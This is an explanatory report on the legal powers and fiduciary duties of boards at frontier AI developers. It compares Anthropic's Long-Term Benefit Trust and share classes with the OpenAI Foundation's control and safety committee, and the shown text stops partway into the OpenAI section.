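# How corporate boards of AI developers oversee frontier research and strategy

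## What a board of directors is and what powers it has at an AI developer

A board of directors is the group legally in charge of a company. It appoints and removes the chief executive, approves major decisions, and answers to whoever has the right to elect it. Frontier developers, the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, all have one. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. The board's role in deciding what to research, how fast to go and whether a model is safe to release depends on company law and on the company's charter, the founding document it files with the state.

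Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, which has a specialist business court, the Court of Chancery. Delaware law governs both Anthropic and OpenAI. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, is instead a Texas corporation, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026). Microsoft is a Washington corporation, and Alibaba's parent company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands. Delaware is still the usual reference point because its courts have decided most of the leading cases.

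### Stockholders, directors and executives

Stockholders elect the directors, normally once a year and with one vote per share. The directors appoint the chief executive, who runs the company with the other officers.

Even a majority of stockholders cannot order a Delaware company to delay a model or close a research programme, because the state's statute places the company's management under the board's direction. They can instead replace the directors, sue them, or sell their shares. They also vote on a few fundamental changes, such as mergers and charter amendments, but the board must approve most of these first.

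Whoever holds a majority of the votes can usually remove a director without giving a reason. But if the charter gives one class of stock the right to elect particular directors, only that class can remove them without cause. Anthropic's structure depends on this rule. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the general stockholder vote fills three of the company's seven board seats, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, fills the other four. Anthropic's co-founders hold 50.1% of the general vote through a jointly owned company, the Founder LLC, so they can choose three directors but cannot remove the Trust's four without cause.

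At an ordinary startup, venture capital firms insist on board seats in return for their money and often hold most of the votes as well, according to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025). This gives them influence over hiring and firing senior managers, pay, budgets, and whether to sell the company. Anthropic's largest outside investors have no such seats or influence. Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, all in shares with no vote on general matters.

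A board's strongest power is to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days. A company's charter can also take this power away from the board. Fortune (2026), citing a letter by critics of the arrangement, reported that only holders of Class B stock can remove Elon Musk as chief executive or chairman of SpaceX, which owns xAI, and that Musk controls that stock. SpaceX's directors therefore cannot dismiss him, as boards elsewhere usually can, and Musk would have to vote for his own removal.

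### What a board decides, delegates and monitors

Some decisions stay with the full board. It must approve a merger before stockholders vote on it, and it authorises new shares and declares dividends. By custom it also approves the annual budget and the largest contracts. At a frontier developer, these financial decisions also determine much of the research strategy. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. By approving contracts on that scale, a board settles much of what the company will train over the next several years, even if it doesn't discuss research.

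The board delegates other work to committees, small groups of directors who can use most of the board's powers within a set remit. American stock exchanges require an audit committee of independent directors, and most listed companies also have committees for pay and for nominating directors. No general rule of company law requires a committee for AI safety. Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require every AI startup to have a board-level safety committee.

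The board only monitors everything else, which at an AI developer includes most of what an outsider would call research, such as which ideas to pursue, when to start a training run and what to test for. It usually includes releases too. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how releases work under OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. An internal group of staff assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors, can halt the release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds, but it has to choose to do so.

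Anthropic's position is less clear. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit mandate for management to defer to the board on such questions. The trustees do not decide them either. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the company's filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Where the documents do not say who decides, officers do so by default, but the board can take over the decision at any time. The board's oversight therefore depends heavily on whether directors hear about the matter in time.

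Charters can also change the rules for board votes. Before Anthropic's stock-market listing, its chief executive could break a tied board vote, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). One of the trust's four seats was vacant then, so the remaining six directors could have split evenly.

### Care, loyalty and the business judgment rule

Directors owe the company two fiduciary duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own and to act in good faith.

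The duty of care was demanding only for a short time. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors personally liable for approving the sale of their company in about two hours, based on a twenty-minute talk by the chief executive. The next year, the state legislature responded by letting companies use their charters to waive damages for breaches of the duty of care. Large companies almost always do so, and their directors owe no damages if they are careless but honest. A charter cannot waive damages for breaches of the duty of loyalty.

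Under the business judgment rule, courts also presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed their decision was good for the company. The plaintiff has to rebut this with facts, typically by showing that directors had a personal stake in the outcome or were grossly negligent in preparing for the decision. If the plaintiff fails, the court will uphold any decision that has a rational business purpose. If the plaintiff shows that most of the board had a conflict of interest, the directors usually have to prove that the transaction was entirely fair.

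Because of this protection, a board faces little legal risk whether it releases a profitable frontier model quickly or holds it back on safety grounds, provided it can connect any delay to the company's long-term interests. Outside special situations such as a sale of the company, Delaware courts leave the choice to the board and do not require directors to maximise short-term profit. Pressure to move fast therefore comes mainly from the people who can replace the directors.

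### The oversight duty

The business judgment rule protects directors' decisions, but it does not obviously cover a board that made no decision because nobody told it there was a problem. Delaware courts began to address this situation in *Caremark* (1996). Caremark was a health-care company that paid about $250 million after federal investigators accused it of paying doctors for referrals. Its stockholders sued the directors for failing to notice. The Court of Chancery approved a settlement that included almost no money, but the judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings important information to them. He also wrote that a claim that directors failed in this duty is "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

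The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty of oversight in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and placed it under the duty of loyalty, so charters cannot waive it. A plaintiff must prove either that the directors utterly failed to set up any reporting system, or that they had one and consciously ignored the reports it produced. Both require bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job, so even gross negligence is not enough.

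For two decades plaintiffs hardly ever got past the first hearing. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) improved their chances somewhat. Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream, and in 2015 its products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had been receiving positive tests for years. The board had no food safety committee, did not schedule regular discussions of the subject and did not require managers to report on it. Its minutes contained no sign that anyone had passed on the warnings. The company argued that it had complied with food regulations and that inspectors had visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court replied that compliance by management did not amount to oversight by the board. It considered food safety "mission critical" for a company with one product and said the directors had to make some effort to monitor it themselves.

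The *Boeing* ruling (2021) applied the same reasoning to a far larger company. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX had killed 346 people. The Court of Chancery found that the stockholders had adequately alleged both kinds of failure. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular process for managers to report on it, and after the first crash the directors treated it largely as a public relations problem. The directors settled before trial for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the court extended the duty to executives within their own areas, so an officer who keeps a serious warning from the board can also be liable.

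These are the exceptions, and there are several reasons why most claims still fail:

- The harm is to the company, so the claim belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether to pursue it. A stockholder who wants to go ahead regardless must show that at least half the directors could not judge the matter impartially.
- The stockholder must show this with specific facts at the very start, before the court orders the company to hand over evidence. The main tool for finding such facts is a right to inspect company records, and Delaware narrowed that right in 2025.
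- Judges separate breaking the law from taking a bad risk. When hackers compromised the software company SolarWinds, stockholders alleged that the full board had gone more than two years without discussing cybersecurity. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim in 2022, partly because the company had broken no law.

The SolarWinds case is probably the closest to an AI developer's situation. A company whose whole business is one family of models resembles Blue Bell, because everything depends on the safety of a single product, and a board with no reporting line on dangerous capabilities would be taking a real legal risk. But a company doesn't break the law by failing to follow its own safety policy unless a statute makes the policy binding. And once a board has a committee, an agenda item and a regular report, a claim against the directors becomes very hard to win, however thin the report,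 so the duty gives directors a channel for information but does little to improve the quality of that information.

### Public benefit corporations and charities

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). Directors of this type of for-profit company must balance stockholders' financial returns, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into the charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, states that the company's public purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

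Directors must balance the three interests, but the duty does not rank them. A director satisfies it with any decision that is informed, free of personal conflict, and not so bad that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. This standard is close to the business judgment rule. The main difference is that directors who give up a large profit for the public purpose are protected without having to claim that the sacrifice will pay off later.

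Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, even if the company's conduct harms customers, employees or members of the public. The stockholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the PBC's shares or, if it is listed, 2% or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less.

For Anthropic, the $2 million threshold is far easier to meet than the 2% threshold. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company, which implies roughly 17 billion shares in all. At the offer price of $83, 2% of them would cost about $28 billion. Meeting the $2 million threshold takes around 24,000 shares, which a small fund or a wealthy individual can afford. Many more people have therefore been able to bring such a case since Anthropic went public in November 2026. Winning is still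 hard, and a successful plaintiff could mostly hope for a court order because, unless the charter provides otherwise, a disinterested director's failure to balance interests properly does not count as bad faith for the purposes of damages.

A charity has no stockholders, and its directors owe their loyalty to its purpose. They must turn down a profit, however large, if the purpose requires it. The main enforcer of this duty is the state attorney general, who has many other charities to watch. OpenAI is controlled by a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, as Stokel-Walker notes, so their duty changes depending on which board they are acting for. OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware reduces the difference between the two duties by requiring the company's directors to put the mission first on safety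 and security.

### Supervoting stock and controlled companies

Many technology companies depart from one vote per share by issuing supervoting stock, which carries more votes than its economic stake would give. Usually, the public holds Class A shares with one vote each, and the founders hold Class B shares with ten votes each. At Meta, supervoting shares give Mark Zuckerberg a majority of the votes even though he owns a minority of the stock. SpaceX also gives Class B shares ten votes each, and their holders have the right to elect a majority of the board. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk had 85% of the votes before the company's share offering.

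In Anthropic's more unusual arrangement, the Founder LLC owns a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. Lichtenberg points out that issuing new stock cannot dilute it. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the share, its votes are split in the same proportion as those of Class A holders. The share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. The founders' majority does not apply to the trust's board seats, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust.

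Unequal voting has become common. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Ritter also found that technology companies with several classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed slightly. This doesn't show that founder control causes good returns, since the founders of the most promising companies are the ones who can demand it. In a letter about SpaceX, the Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026), an association of pension funds and other large shareholders, argued that unequal voting entrenches managers and damages value in the long run. It objected in particular that SpaceX's Class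 B rights have no expiry date.

On Nasdaq, a "controlled company" is one where a single person, group or other company holds more than half of the votes for electing directors. Such a company does not need a majority of independent directors or fully independent committees for pay and nominations, but it must still have an independent audit committee. SpaceX stated before its offering that it would use the exemptions. Anthropic also describes itself as a controlled company, even though its founders' votes decide only three of seven board seats.

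When the chief executive also controls the shareholder vote, the board supervises someone who can replace it. Directors can still argue, ask for information and resign, but they cannot win a dispute that the executive is determined to pursue.

Dedicated safety committees are rare. SpaceX planned two board committees, one for audit and one for compensation and nominations, according to Business Reporter. The table shows the arrangements at each company. The entries for OpenAI and Anthropic date from November 2026, those for xAI come from SpaceX's filings of May and June 2026, and those for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba come from their 2025 annual filings.

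| Developer | Who elects the board | Who can outvote whom | Board committee for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes every director | Other investors cannot outvote the Foundation on board seats, though it owns only 26% | Yes. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four directors, the general vote three | Founders outvote all other stockholders on general matters. With employees they can overrule the trust, on Mowshowitz's reading | None reported |
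| Alphabet | Stockholders, with ten votes for each Class B share | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the votes | No dedicated one. The audit and compliance committee covers risk in general |
| Meta | Stockholders, with ten votes for each Class B share | Mark Zuckerberg outvotes everyone else | No dedicated one. The audit and risk oversight committee covers risk in general |
| Microsoft | Stockholders, one vote per share | Nobody has a majority. Index-fund managers are the largest holders | No dedicated one. The environmental, social and public policy committee oversees responsible-AI policy |
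| xAI (SpaceX) | Class B holders elect a majority, and all voting stock elects the rest | Elon Musk outvotes everyone else, and only Class B votes can remove him | None among the committees planned for the listing |
| Alibaba | Shareholders vote, but a partnership of senior managers nominates a majority of the directors | Shareholders can reject a nominee, and the partnership can then install an interim director. Ending its nomination right takes 95% of votes cast | No dedicated one. A compliance and risk committee covers risk in general |

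## The case for a trust that elects the directors: Anthropic

At most frontier developers, the people who can replace the directors own stock and gain when the company grows. In 2023 Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees own no stock in the company and now have the right to elect four of its seven directors.

### The argument for electors with no stake

When Anthropic announced the trust, it said its leaders expected advanced AI to affect many people who are neither customers nor stockholders, and expected a few decisions to matter far more than the rest. The directors of a public benefit corporation may give weight to outsiders' interests, but stockholders still elect them. The law protects a director who votes to delay a profitable model, but stockholders may still replace that director. Trustees who own no shares lose no money from the delay, so a director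 they elect can vote for it and stay on the board.

The company gave the race to market as an example. It wanted its leaders to have a reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, and to secure them against theft by foreign governments, even if a rival released something first. It expected conflicts between commercial success and safety to be uncommon. In its view, commercial success usually pays for safety research and the two aims are compatible.

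A charity could also put a mission first, but it cannot sell shares, and training frontier models costs far more than donors are likely to give. Under Anthropic's arrangement, investors keep their full claim on profits but give up the power to choose most directors.

The public offering of November 2026 is good evidence that investors will accept this. Anthropic (2026) reported gross proceeds of about $119.5 billion, with $93.5 billion from the public offering and $26 billion from a private sale to seven chip and computing companies, all at $83 a share. The public investors bought even though the company had warned them in its filing, quoted by Lichtenberg, that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote, and the seven companies bought shares that gave them no general vote.

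Investors' willingness to pay full price is much weaker evidence that the trust will put safety ahead of profit when the two conflict. They may have paid it because they believe the trust never will.

Anthropic called the trust an experiment when announcing it, and declined to present it as a model for other companies.

### How the trustees get their power and what they can do with it

The LTBT is a purpose trust under Delaware law. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust, such as the children of the person who set it up, can sue if the trustees mismanage it. A purpose trust has a goal instead of beneficiaries, in this case the same public purpose as Anthropic's charter, so someone else has to hold the trustees to it. In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the Yale law professor John Morley and colleagues, who helped design the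 trust, explained that the company can enforce its terms, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. Members of the public cannot, although the trust exists for their benefit.

The trust has places for five trustees. Anthropic chose the first five, and the trustees have chosen their own successors since then. According to Zinner, a majority of the existing trustees appoints each new one after notifying the board's Nominating and Governance Committee, and each trustee serves a one-year term that the others can renew without limit. Anthropic adds that the trustees consult the company before they choose. Neither the notice nor the consultation amounts to a veto, but Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sits on that committee, so management learns the candidate's name before the appointment takes effect.

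The trust holds a single share of Class T stock, which carries no claim on profits but lets the trust elect and remove the Class T directors. Anthropic phased this power in. Morley and colleagues described a board of five on which the trust would first choose one director, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached certain milestones. In February 2026, a new charter gave the trust four of the seven board seats.

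The trustees are also entitled to advance notice of some decisions. According to loops, the charter in force before the offering required Anthropic to notify the trust before it transferred a sufficiently capable model to someone else, or before a majority of its shares changed hands. The trustees could not forbid either transaction. If they objected, they had to persuade the directors to block it, or replace directors who refused, before management completed the deal. A few weeks' notice would probably give them enough time, but a few days might not.

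Trustees cannot tell a director how to vote. All seven directors owe the same legal duties to the company, whoever elected them. Class T directors differ from the others in who can dismiss them and, usually, in how much Anthropic stock they own. Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested, but it does not describe the directors they elect that way.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic rearranged its voting rights before it listed. In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* cited people familiar with the plan who said the company was asking shareholders to give its co-founders control of most corporate votes. Three founders of Palantir, a data-analysis company, control a similar special class of stock. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, set out the resulting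 voting rights.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | Yes | One per share, and together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | Same as Class A | None, unless the law requires a vote |
| F | The Founder LLC, which has one share | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
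| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has one share | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

Class N stock generally turns into Class A when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake on the open market, the new owners would therefore get votes, but more people would be sharing the same 49.9%.

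The Founder LLC's members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann, whom Anthropic had long counted among its founders, is not one of them. The company told Dina (2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*) that it was still fair to call him a co-founder, but he has no say in how the LLC votes.

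A majority of the founders who remain in the LLC, currently four of seven, decides how to vote the Class F share. The share survives with as few as three members, so if four founders left, two of the remaining three could control a majority of the general vote at a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

Lichtenberg calculates that each founder could give away 98% of his or her shares and still have a say over the Class F vote. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price, and would have about $4 billion worth left after fulfilling the pledge.

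That is hard to reconcile with the original argument for the trust, which was that people with no stake should have the final say. Anthropic defends the founders' votes on a different ground. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report of October 2026, quotes the company's description of the co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". On this view, the founders know the mission better than anyone, the trust is a safeguard in case they fail it, and neither is threatened by a vote of outside investors. That will appeal to people who trust the founders. But the offering strengthened the founders and left the trust with the same four seats, which matters to anyone who wanted a check on them.

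### What 50.1% decides

Before the offering, common stockholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei to the board. Holders of voting preferred stock, the kind that venture investors usually buy, elected Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. The trust filled the other four seats. The founders' majority now fills all three seats that the trust doesn't, so the investors have lost the one seat they could fill.

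The founders' 50.1% also lets them decide shareholder proposals and other questions put to stockholders generally, but it gives them no vote on the four Class T directors.

A merger, like most charter amendments, needs approval from both the board and the stockholders. The trust's four directors can block either at the board if they vote together, and the founders can block either at the stockholder vote.

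Only the board can dismiss the chief executive, and the trust's directors hold four of its seven seats. If the founders' three directors voted against dismissal, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote for it. If one of them disagreed, the motion would fail by four votes to three. The trustees could then remove the dissenter, elect someone else and have the board vote again. Determined trustees should eventually win, but it would take time and everyone at the company would know about the dispute.

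Zinner notes that one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval, so the trustees can fill only three on their own. If that approval did not come and the fourth seat stayed empty, the board would be evenly split between three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by the founders' vote, and the trust would not have the majority that four seats would give it.

Something close to this happened in 2026, for a more ordinary reason. At the start of April the board had six members, three of whom the trust had chosen: Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell. On April 14 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, which gave it four of the seven directors and its first working majority. Kreps stepped down on May 22, apparently because of a conflict of interest, leaving the trust with three of six. It had not replaced him by October 7, when loops urged it to do so promptly.

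Between February, when it received the right to four seats, and early October, the trust therefore had a sitting majority for 38 days. For the rest of that time, the chief executive could have broken a tie as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. The two Amodeis and Razavi could then have carried an ordinary motion against all three of the trust's directors. The case for the trust depends on who would win such a vote, and for more than four months it would have been management. There is no sign that the board ever divided in this way.

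The trust has been slow to fill its own vacancies too. Jason Matheny, who runs the research organisation RAND, left in December 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest, and Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. The trust then had only three trustees for over a year, until Richard Fontaine joined in June 2025. One of the five places was empty again when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November 2026.

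At Anthropic, a single empty seat removes the independent directors' majority, a risk the trustees could reduce by keeping a candidate ready. Defenders of the trust's pace point out that it had no deadline for using its rights and that a few months is a reasonable time to look for the right director. That would be a sufficient answer at a company where independent directors had a larger majority.

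### Chairs, committees and the board after the founders

Daniela Amodei chairs the board, and Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, is its lead independent director. Because of the trust's power over the board, Anthropic is legally a controlled company and does not have to leave nominations to independent directors. KSL reports that it used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee. The trust's majority is meant to keep the board independent of management, but it also allows an executive to help choose nominees.

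Anthropic's board has a committee for AI safety, called the safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its two members were Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft who also worked in the first Trump White House. The trust elected both. If the committee's reports reach the full board, directors whom the founders cannot remove will present them.

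Once most of the founders have gone and the Class F share has lapsed, the board will divide into three groups of similar size. Each group will serve three years, and only one will come up for election each year. Many American companies used to have staggered boards like this as a defence against takeovers, but most large ones have given them up because investors dislike them. Anthropic has long worried about powerful AI falling into the wrong hands. A buyer who accumulated most of the Class A stock would need up to three years to replace the directors elected by the general vote, and would still not control the four seats filled by the trust.

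A staggered board could also weaken the trust. Under Delaware law, stockholders can remove the directors of a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the charter provides otherwise. The trustees can credibly threaten to replace a Class T director who sides with management only if they can do so promptly and without proving cause. They will need the charter to preserve that power after the founders leave, when Mowshowitz expects the trust to be running the company.

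Anthropic has also planned for losing the trust. According to KSL, even if the Class T share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. That offers some protection, but the provisions leave directors wide discretion, and Anthropic created the trust because it doubted the provisions would be enough.

### Who can override the trust

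The most serious objection to the trust is that stockholders may be able to disable it. Morley and colleagues described "failsafe" provisions under which a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majorities would rise as the trust gained seats. The designers included these provisions because nobody had tried a structure like this before, and a mistake in the design might otherwise have been permanent.

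In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who was then tracking AI companies' safety commitments, pointed out in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not disclosed how large the supermajority had to be or published the trust agreement. If a few big investors could put those votes together, trustees would know that doing anything the investors disliked put the trust itself at risk. Stein-Perlman did not claim that this was the case, but objected that Anthropic was asking for credit for a safeguard without showing that the trust could do anything stockholders opposed.

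Some of the numbers came out soon afterwards. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, published on Stein-Perlman's site AI Lab Watch, went through the charter that Anthropic had filed with the state of Delaware. It contained two ways to reach the threshold for changing the trust's rights:

- 85% of all the votes, leaving out the trust's own.
- The founders' consent, together with half of the Series A preferred stock (from Anthropic's first large funding round) and 75% of the other voting preferred stock.

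Three quarters of the directors also had to agree. On a board of five that meant four people, so once the trust had elected three directors, at least two of them would have had to vote to weaken it. The trust was much better protected than the critics had feared. But the trust agreement was still private and could have contained an easier way to weaken the trust.

By October 2026 the charter was stricter, and loops found that it allowed the Class T share to become ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust itself and supermajorities of several other classes. Any means of overriding the trustees had to be in the trust agreement. That fits the view of Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor whose paper Fortune (2026) described in June. Fried considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, mainly because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust, a power Stein-Perlman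 had treated as a possible fatal flaw.

The offering appears to have moved this power from investors to insiders. On Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees matter because of the Class E stock, which Anthropic issues to staff other than the co-founders. It has no financial value and carries a vote only on certain limited matters, which Popular AI summarises as specified protections. The founders' share carries no vote on the trust's seats, so they would need the employees' votes to affect those seats.

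How much this weakens the trust depends partly on how many employees would have to agree. If it takes a large supermajority, the founders would have to persuade thousands of people, many of whom joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety. Stokel-Walker thinks the structure would be very difficult to change, because any change needs substantial agreement from several parties. Outside investors, whose impatience the trust was meant to resist, would have no part in the decision. The new override therefore seems to protect the trust from Amazon, Google or an activist fund better than the old one did.

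It looks worse as protection against Anthropic's own management. Suppose the trust's directors wanted to hold back a model and the founders wanted to release it. An override would need the consent of the founders, who would be a party to the dispute, and of employees who work for them and own stock that might lose value if the release were late. Some of those employees would surely side with the trust, but it is still odd for a check on executives to depend on how their own staff vote.

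### What outsiders could see

For three years, almost everything the public knew about the trust came from Anthropic or from people who had helped design it. In October 2026, loops observed that the trust agreement was still unpublished and that the trust did not have to file anything publicly. The charter also implied that the trust was party to a separate unpublished voting agreement, and outsiders could not rule out that this agreement bound the trust to elect particular directors.

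Anthropic gave its answer in the prospectus for its offering, where it had to describe the structure to investors. The prospectus explains how trustees gain and keep their seats, which directors they elect and what they have no authority to do. Because a company that misstates something important in a prospectus is liable to the people who bought its shares, investors and the public can put more weight on this account than on a website announcement. But it came late, more than two years after the trust began choosing directors, and loops had argued that a company whose stated purpose is to serve humanity owed the public an earlier look.

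### Who the trustees are

The trust's independence also depends on who the trustees are. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for decisions of this size was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, and Frazier thought this could either help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

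That doubt has weakened, because at least nine people have now served and only one of the first five, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remains. Shah chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security as a member of the group JASON, joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The trustees have turned over quickly for a body that is supposed to take the long view. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and had left by late October.

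Bernanke has a public reputation that does not depend on Anthropic, so he could make news by resigning in protest. The others could too, to a lesser degree. In a crisis, that ability may matter as much as the formal right to elect directors.

None of the four has made a career in AI safety research, although Anthropic's filing lists AI safety first among the trust's intended fields of expertise. Mowshowitz concludes that the LTBT looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. Christiano, one of the best-known AI safety researchers, left the trust less than a year after the public announcement, and in September 2026 he joined the board of the charity that controls OpenAI.

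One reply is that the trustees do not need this expertise, because they never have to decide whether a model is safe. Their job is to recognise directors who are competent, hard to intimidate and willing to ask for bad news, and people who have run a central bank or a large health charity have had practice at that. They can also ask researchers for advice about candidates.

This works if the directors have the expertise instead. Those the trust has chosen come from business software, streaming video, corporate finance and medicine. Narasimhan's experience is the most relevant. Anthropic credits him with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, and Daniela Amodei said when he joined that he had spent years getting powerful technology to people safely and at scale. He has had to decide whether a product was safe enough to sell. But a drug company makes that decision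 after clinical trials in a form that a regulator prescribes, and the regulator can refuse approval. Anthropic designs many of its own tests, and its staff interpret the results. On a hard technical question, the trustees would rely on directors who would themselves rely on people who report to the chief executive.

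## The case for control by a charity with a safety committee: OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, appoints and can replace every director of the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC, and owns a large stake in it. A committee of the Foundation's board, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), can stop a release. Two of the SSC's members are AI researchers. Anthropic's trustees can also replace directors, but they have no say over any particular model, and none of the current trustees has a background in AI research.

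### OpenAI's argument

The Foundation's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Because it is a charity, no investor can buy control of it or vote out its directors. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit has governed the for-profit business since the business began and continues to do so under the present structure.

The Foundation also shares in the profits. When OpenAI outlined the plan, it valued the charity's stake at more than $100 billion and said the charity's resources would grow with the company. The charity can spend its share on medical research or protection against AI risks, regardless of what the company funds.

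The SSC can also intervene in a single decision, by requiring a safeguard or holding back one model, without removing anyone from their job. Anthropic's trustees can act only through the directors. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* calls the arrangement "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today".

### From the 2015 nonprofit to the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing and staff, and capped what investors could earn from it. The earliest investors could make up to 100 times their money, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board governed both organizations, and in 2023 it used that power to dismiss Sam Altman, who was reinstated five days later.

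OpenAI then proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and worked on it with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits their "engagement and prompting" for OpenAI's decision to keep the nonprofit in charge. The two offices negotiated conditions for several more months, and OpenAI announced the new structure on October 28, 2025.

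The restructuring removed the caps. All investors now hold ordinary stock, and the Foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors had the rest.

Critics thought the charity had sold too cheaply. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that a fair exchange would have left the charity with more than half the shares, because it was giving up its claim to the gains if AGI goes well and the company is worth trillions. OpenAI answers that the Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The warrant would give the Foundation some compensation in roughly the cases Mowshowitz had in mind, but OpenAI's description of it omits the number of shares, so outsiders cannot tell how much.

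### How the Foundation controls the company

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, Class N, whatever the size of its stake. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors while the Foundation holds that stock. The board can also remove directors, though the memorandum does not make that power exclusive. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the restructuring, describes it as a "non-exclusive right to fire". Someone else might therefore be able to dismiss a director the Foundation wanted to keep, but only the Foundation could choose the replacement.

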